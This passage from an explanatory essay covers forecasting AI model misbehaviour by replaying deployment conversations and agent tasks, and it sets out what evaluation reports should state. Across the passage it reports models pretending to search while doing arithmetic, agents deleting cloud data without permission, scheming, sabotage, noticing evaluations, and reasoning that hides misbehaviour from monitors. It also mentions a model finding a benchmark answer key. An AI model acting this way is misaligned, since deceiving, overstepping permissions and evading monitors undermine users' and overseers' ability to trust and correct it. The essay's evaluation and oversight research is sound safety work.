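| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
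| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer to the rate in use than the old rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). The researchers' score gives more weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decided this average result. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where prediction matters most, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

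That split makes the simulation look better than it would in practice, because before release an evaluator knows only which changes are forecast, not which will happen. The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that rates in six categories would change by roughly a factor of two or more from GPT-5.2's real rates. Four of them moved in the predicted direction. The exceptions were fabricated facts and calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes errors in the tail as roughly ten times larger than the median.

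Only the first set of "advance" predictions was made entirely before GPT-5.4 came out, and it did not significantly beat either baseline. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation still beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

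### Did the replayed conversations look like tests?

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In its own replies, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of runs in the traditional evaluations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

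This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment can't show whether the new model would notice. Similar recognition rates also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Comparing forecasts with real rates gives better evidence about behaviour, since it would reveal a difference whatever the cause.

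### What has to be true for a forecast to hold?

Because the team could later replay GPT-5.4's own conversations too, it could divide each forecast error into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The second is the error from generating replies in an imitation of ChatGPT instead of in ChatGPT. With a perfect imitation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Most of the worst errors were therefore engineering problems, and Williams and colleagues suspect that a difference in how they sampled replies caused many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a smaller discrepancy in a later version. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for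 disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

Even a perfect imitation of ChatGPT would leave three assumptions.

Predicting a new model's fault rate by replaying old conversations assumes that users will behave as before. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies about programming and 1 of every 100,000 others. If programming makes up 10% of use, the overall rate is 1.9 per 100,000. If the new model is so good at programming that the share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 4.6, even though the model responds to each message exactly as the simulation predicted. Reweighting the replayed conversations would fix this if someone could forecast the new shares, but it can't account for new kinds of request, such as those that depend on a new tool. World events and school terms also change what people ask. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one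 model and the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions explain an unknown part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

*The simulation assumes that the old model's earlier replies don't matter.* It replaces only the last reply, so the new model continues a conversation the old model shaped. If the old model declined a dangerous request at the start, the user may have given up, and the replay can't show what the new model would have said by the tenth message. A new model that gradually encourages a user's delusions might look harmless when it takes over from a more sensible one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The 2.5-fold limit is also reassuring because it covers changes in both users and earlier replies, but it comes from one pair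 of fairly similar models.

*The grader is equally accurate on both models.* Checking forecasts after release can't fully test this, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If it misses half of all lies in both models, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms also matter when misbehaviour is this rare. If a grader catches every real case but also flags 10 innocent replies in every 100,000, a doubling of the true rate from 5 to 10 per 100,000 raises the measured rate only from 15 to 20. The graders also read the model's reasoning, so a model that reveals less of its intentions there can seem better behaved. People could check a random sample of replies from each model, but they would need a very large sample to find the cases the grader missed.

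Comparing two simulations removes some of these errors. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 answer the same GPT-5.5 conversations and reported the relative change. Any flaw that multiplies both rates by the same factor then cancels out. For harassment, the GPT-5.4 forecast was well below GPT-5.2's real rate, which wrongly suggested a large fall. A comparison of simulations showed almost no change, which was close to the truth.

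Forecasts can easily go unchecked after release. According to the same card, OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future. Some forecasts will never have an outcome to check, because a developer that sees an alarming one should fix the model before releasing it. The forecasts that do get checked will therefore tend to be reassuring.

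### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. For their replays, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, because giving an unreleased model access to the live systems might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had done.

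The tool simulator had access to a record of the original run, past tool responses, a copy of the code from that time, and read-only online services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the rate was about 42% in two later tests.

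OpenAI has partly checked one such forecast. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. In monitoring its staff's use, OpenAI then found an increase of similar size. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's tasks.

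OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, but two of the problems already described could account for part of it.

Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, but this comparison selects tasks by what the models wrote and can't rule out unspoken suspicion. Because other models did the original work, we also can't tell how much of the increase comes from the simulation and how much from Astra being more suspicious in general. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by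 Simulating Deployment* suggested that tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger such suspicion in both real and simulated use.

Second, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, it would flag Sol twice as often as Astra even if both misbehaved equally often. That gap is probably too large for actions like deleting data, which a monitor can see without reading the reasoning. The problem is more serious for deception, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same without the reasoning.

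### Can outsiders do it?

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat its forecasts or check the real rates. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more.

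That is a surprisingly good result for such old data. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, and that difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that WildChat was much worse at predicting behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all misaligned behaviour, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. The direction is plausible because about two thirds of WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages.

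Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated tests with invented scenarios, and the two sets of results ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Perhaps behaviour in ordinary chat is partly informative about behaviour when the stakes are high. But they point out that Petri's overall score may instead depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious faults.

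### Harms too rare to see in a sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations, but would happen about a hundred times in a billion.

New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to predict, because someone has to recognise them. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common example, and the researchers already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit never misses a new kind of misaligned behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

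In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply to it will show a given behaviour. A model may refuse a request every time in a test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Researchers can calculate the chance that a model will produce a specific harmful sentence directly from the probabilities it assigns to each word.

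The method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Under this rule, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have a p of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures, but the trend would show that failures become more likely as the number of queries grows.

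To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. The average error of the main method was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

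These were tests against larger samples of the same artificial queries, not against a real deployment. Each "deployment" was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and extrapolating to billions of queries assumes the line stays straight. Williams and colleagues say future simulations could build on the work, but they don't use it in their own forecasts.

They also suggest deliberately replaying more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If an evaluator includes risky conversations at 100 times their natural rate, each failure in them counts as a hundredth of a failure. This is a form of importance sampling, one of the techniques compared in the Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which describes an experiment on rare single-word outputs. Measuring rare failures this way takes fewer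 conversations, provided that the evaluator knows roughly which ones are likely to produce them.

Extrapolation and importance sampling both assume that future queries resemble past ones, which is least likely to be true of attacks. If one person finds a prompt that reliably gets weapon instructions from a model and posts it online, a query that used to appear once in a billion messages could appear thousands of times the next day.

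## What should an evaluation report state?

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, which fixed what they were predicting, so they could later check the forecasts against real use. Evaluators can do the same for any test by filling in a short form before they run it. The nine fields in the form below extend the lists in E9(R1) and in Binette and Reiter's version for machine learning. The entries are invented and describe two tests of the same model.

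| Field | Cyber capability test | Sabotage propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether to release the model to the public without extra safeguards against hacking | Whether to let the model work on the company's code with nobody watching |
| Model version | The 3 March version, retrained to comply with every request | The 3 March version, as staff will use it |
| Configurations | Any prompts, tools and scaffold that five skilled attackers could build in three months, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt; no fine-tuning, since the weights stay private | The company's coding scaffold, with its usual prompt, tools and permissions |
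| Target population | Attacks on web applications and Linux servers that take an expert up to ten hours, with no active defender | Coding tasks that staff will give the model over the next three months |
| Outcome and scoring | Solved if any of ten attempts finds the secret string and a reviewer sees no cheating | Sabotage if the model deliberately damages or weakens its work, or tries to; a judge model flags runs and two people decide |
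| Refusals and failed runs | Repeat crashed runs; reword the prompt after a refusal, and count any task still refused as solved | Repeat crashed runs; count open refusals as no sabotage and report them separately |
| Summary measure | Share of tasks solved in the best configuration, with a 95% upper limit | Share of runs with sabotage, with a 95% upper limit |
| Comparison | A limit of 30%, set in advance | A limit of 1 in 10,000, set in advance |
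| Assumptions | The test tasks resemble the target attacks; these attackers would not find a better setup | The next three months' tasks resemble last month's; the model acts the same in a replay as in use; the reviewers catch nearly all sabotage |

Suppose the cyber team chooses its best setup on development tasks and runs it on 120 new ones, of which it solves 24. The estimate is 20%, with an upper limit of about 27%. The team can claim that the model would succeed at less than 30% of such attacks, provided that five skilled attackers couldn't build a better setup in three months. Without that condition, the result is only a lower bound on the capability K. A reader who expects attackers to do better can dispute that line of the form.

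The sabotage team replays 3,000 of last month's tasks and finds no sabotage. This puts the upper limit on the sabotage rate at 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 800 if the reviewers catch only 80% of sabotage. The team was willing to accept a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it could have worked out before the test that 3,000 tasks were too few to support the decision, even if it found no sabotage. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with reviewers who catch 80%, it would need about 37,000 tasks with no detected case.

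### What official texts require

The most demanding official text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

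Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. They must also describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and how they ran and scored each evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

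The chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its examples of good practice include adequate samples, control of confounding, and a record of how the test environment differs from the real world. The chapter doesn't list construct validity as a requirement, although its definition of external validity partly covers it.

When companies elicit a model's behavior, they have to match both what the relevant misusers could achieve and the scaffolds and tools the companies expect the model to have in ordinary use. These are two different sets of configurations, like those in the two columns of the form, so a company should report a result for each.

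The chapter is less clear about propensities. It lists ten, including "lawlessness" and harmful resistance to having goals changed. It defines elicitation as work to enhance a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that evaluators can measure their full range. Enhancing a capability helps to estimate K, while enhancing a propensity helps to estimate W, the worst rate in any plausible situation. Enhancing a propensity would also inflate an estimate of R, the rate in use. A company could follow the chapter and report either W or R, so it needs to state which.

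The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives more practical detail, advising evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, record the settings they tried and discarded, and check judge models' judgments against people's. The network's members are nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document, the network's first of this kind, in July 2026.

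It also suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items for tuning and the rest for the final score. With 60 hacking tasks, that could leave only 15 for the final test, and a 20% success rate would then have a margin of error of about ±20 points. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a small suite needs a different split. It doesn't cover propensity evaluations, uplift studies, red-teaming or the interpretation of results, and it leaves the problems specific to testing agents mostly to other guides. It would therefore help with much of the cyber entry but hardly at all with the sabotage entry.

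The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide came out in January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. The network's July document still links to that draft, and there seems to be no final version. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network also refers readers to it for model settings, scoring and the design of agents' scaffolds. The draft therefore covers the fields for the decision, configurations, scoring and summary measure, while Keller and colleagues' companion guide, AI 800-3, covers the target population. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a separate draft on uplift.

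The table compares the two finished texts with the form.

| Field | EU chapter | Network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Yes |
| Configurations | Yes, for misuse and for expected use | Yes, including discarded settings |
| Target population | Partly, through risk scenarios | Partly, through scope and exclusions |
| Outcome and scoring | Yes | Yes |
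| Refusals and failed runs | Partly: staff and money to find and fix them | Partly: a search of the logs |
| Summary measure | Partly: all relevant results, in any suitable form | Yes, with its uncertainty |
| Comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Assumptions | Partly: those about use | Partly: the benchmark's limitations |

Neither text requires a rule for counting refusals, although the choice of rule alone moved the score from 20% to 27% in the hypothetical hacking test. They also don't require the population to be defined precisely enough for a reader to tell whether a particular attack belongs to it.

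Companies already report some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what eight developers disclosed about elicitation alongside the EU requirement. The disclosures include flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in some weapons tests.

### Can developers justify their assumptions?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was adequate.

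They interpret the second assumption strictly, to mean that a model that fails the proxy task must be unable to do the dangerous task by any other route. The cyber entry would not meet this standard if the company used it to claim that the model can't break into businesses, because an agent that fails against every practice server might still trick an employee into revealing a password. It could meet the standard if the claim covered only the narrower population that the form names.

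Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because evaluators can compare their own skill and access with those of human attackers. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no person has thought of or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough in scaling for developers to stop before the dangerous ability arrives.

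They would halt the development of high-risk systems unless experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. Since they also think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, their proposal would in effect stop such development now. That may be right, but they don't compare what would be lost by halting with what would be lost by continuing. Requiring assumptions to be declared and justified is useful either way, because a regulator can't assess an assumption that nobody has stated.

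### How much can a clean result prove?

When a red team finds nothing, readers need to know how far that should change their minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possible harm rates. Suppose the rate is either 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the rate is the higher one are multiplied by

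Λ₀ = (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it makes Λ₀ about 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate fall almost fourteenfold. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run reduces the odds by only 23%.

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. If releasing an unsafe model would cost L times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test, a company should release it only if

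Λ₀ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

With L = 100 and even odds, this takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. An evaluator who hasn't named the decision can't calculate how many prompts are enough.

Many red teams adapt each prompt to the model's previous answers. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the prompts aren't independent. One campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, even five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold.

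Evaluators therefore need to estimate both rates, using models they already know to be safe or unsafe. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are one way to estimate the success rate against unsafe models. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

These calculations have two limits. First, the "acceptable" hypothesis in the example is a harm rate of 0.5%, which would be disastrous for some harms. Second, the calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The benchmark prompts therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble what attackers send.

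### From a score to a restricted claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit, TRACE, that starts with a published claim and ends with the version of it that the evidence supports. The auditor first quotes the claim and records its logical form, which may be that a model can do something, that it does so at a certain rate, or that the rate stays below a limit. The auditor also records the scoring rule, the model version and the intended deployment.

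Next, the auditor builds deployment-like versions of the test tasks and has people try to tell them from the originals. The auditor then runs the model on both versions to estimate the Evaluation Differential. Removing suspicious features one at a time shows which ones changed the model's behaviour.

The auditor then restricts the claim according to its type. A claim that the model can do something still holds under the test conditions. If the model behaved differently between the versions, a claim about how often it does something in use becomes a range or a one-sided bound. A claim that a rate stays below a limit fails if the difference between the versions would put the rate above that limit. If nobody can build a convincing deployment-like version, readers should treat the claim as weakened until there is better evidence.

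In the sabotage entry, an audit like this would test the assumption that the model acts the same in a replay as in use. Its reliability depends on how realistic the deployment-like version is, since a model may notice clues that people miss. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied it to published reports without making new measurements.

### Published claims against the form

One of those reports concerns a capability claim, Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp. It is clear about the model, tasks and scoring but not the target population. If the score is meant to show how well the model researches questions for users, the report also needs to give the model's performance on comparable questions from ordinary conversations. Without that, Vishwarupe and colleagues would restrict the claim to performance on the benchmark, where the model found the answer key in some cases.

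They also examine the propensity claim that OpenAI and Apollo Research's training reduced scheming. The comparison before and after training is clear, but the published report gives no usable limit on the acceptable rate of scheming and no results from deployment-like tasks. The restricted claim therefore covers only covert behaviour in the tests.

A recent OpenAI system card comes closer to a complete entry. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed coding tasks, and the outcome, tasks and comparison are all clear. Its weak point is the assumption that the monitor catches the same share of both models' misbehaviour, since it may catch a smaller share of Astra's.

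Even an exact count can be ambiguous. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, released in 2023, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but the card counted prompts. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. A claim about use needs the share of responses, because those are what users receive. In a preliminary review of nine such company documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

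### Objections to the form

A report can state a target that can't be measured. No test can cover every setup that attackers might build, and some harms are too rare to measure. Even if 100,000 prompts produce no harm, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000 fall by less than half. A company might also fill the last field with phrases that don't commit it to anything.

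The objection is correct, but it is a reason to fill in the form early, because a team that discovers its target is out of reach can then choose a narrower one or look for other evidence before spending money on the evaluation. For very rare harms, Kaur recommends declaring that clean tests of any feasible size can't establish safety, and naming the evidence the company relies on instead. That is more useful to a regulator than a report of zero failures. Empty phrases are harder to prevent, which is a good reason for the outside review that Barnett and Thiergart propose.

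A detailed report can also do harm. Published tasks may end up in training data, and a list of overlooked ways to make a weapon would help people trying to make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that developers could train a model against a published method of detecting test awareness, so that the signs of awareness disappear while the behaviour stays the same.

Most of the form is safe to publish, however, because the number of tasks, the rule for refusals and the token budget wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Companies can give the sensitive entries to a regulator and trusted outside evaluators, and keep some tests secret. The EU chapter works roughly this way, giving the AI Office the full report and the public at most a summary with sensitive details removed. CSET criticises how little companies have to publish, and the criticism seems fair, since a company could withhold a denominator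 because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. A better rule would be to publish every field by default and give a reason for each omission.

Fixed targets also go out of date. The cyber entry's 50 million tokens may look small in a year, and staff may give the model different work once they trust it. A report should therefore put an expiry date on its claim. Under the EU chapter, companies generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and also when new tools, larger computing budgets or doubts about external validity undermine their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. When evaluators change a target, they should test at least one model against both versions, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the test.
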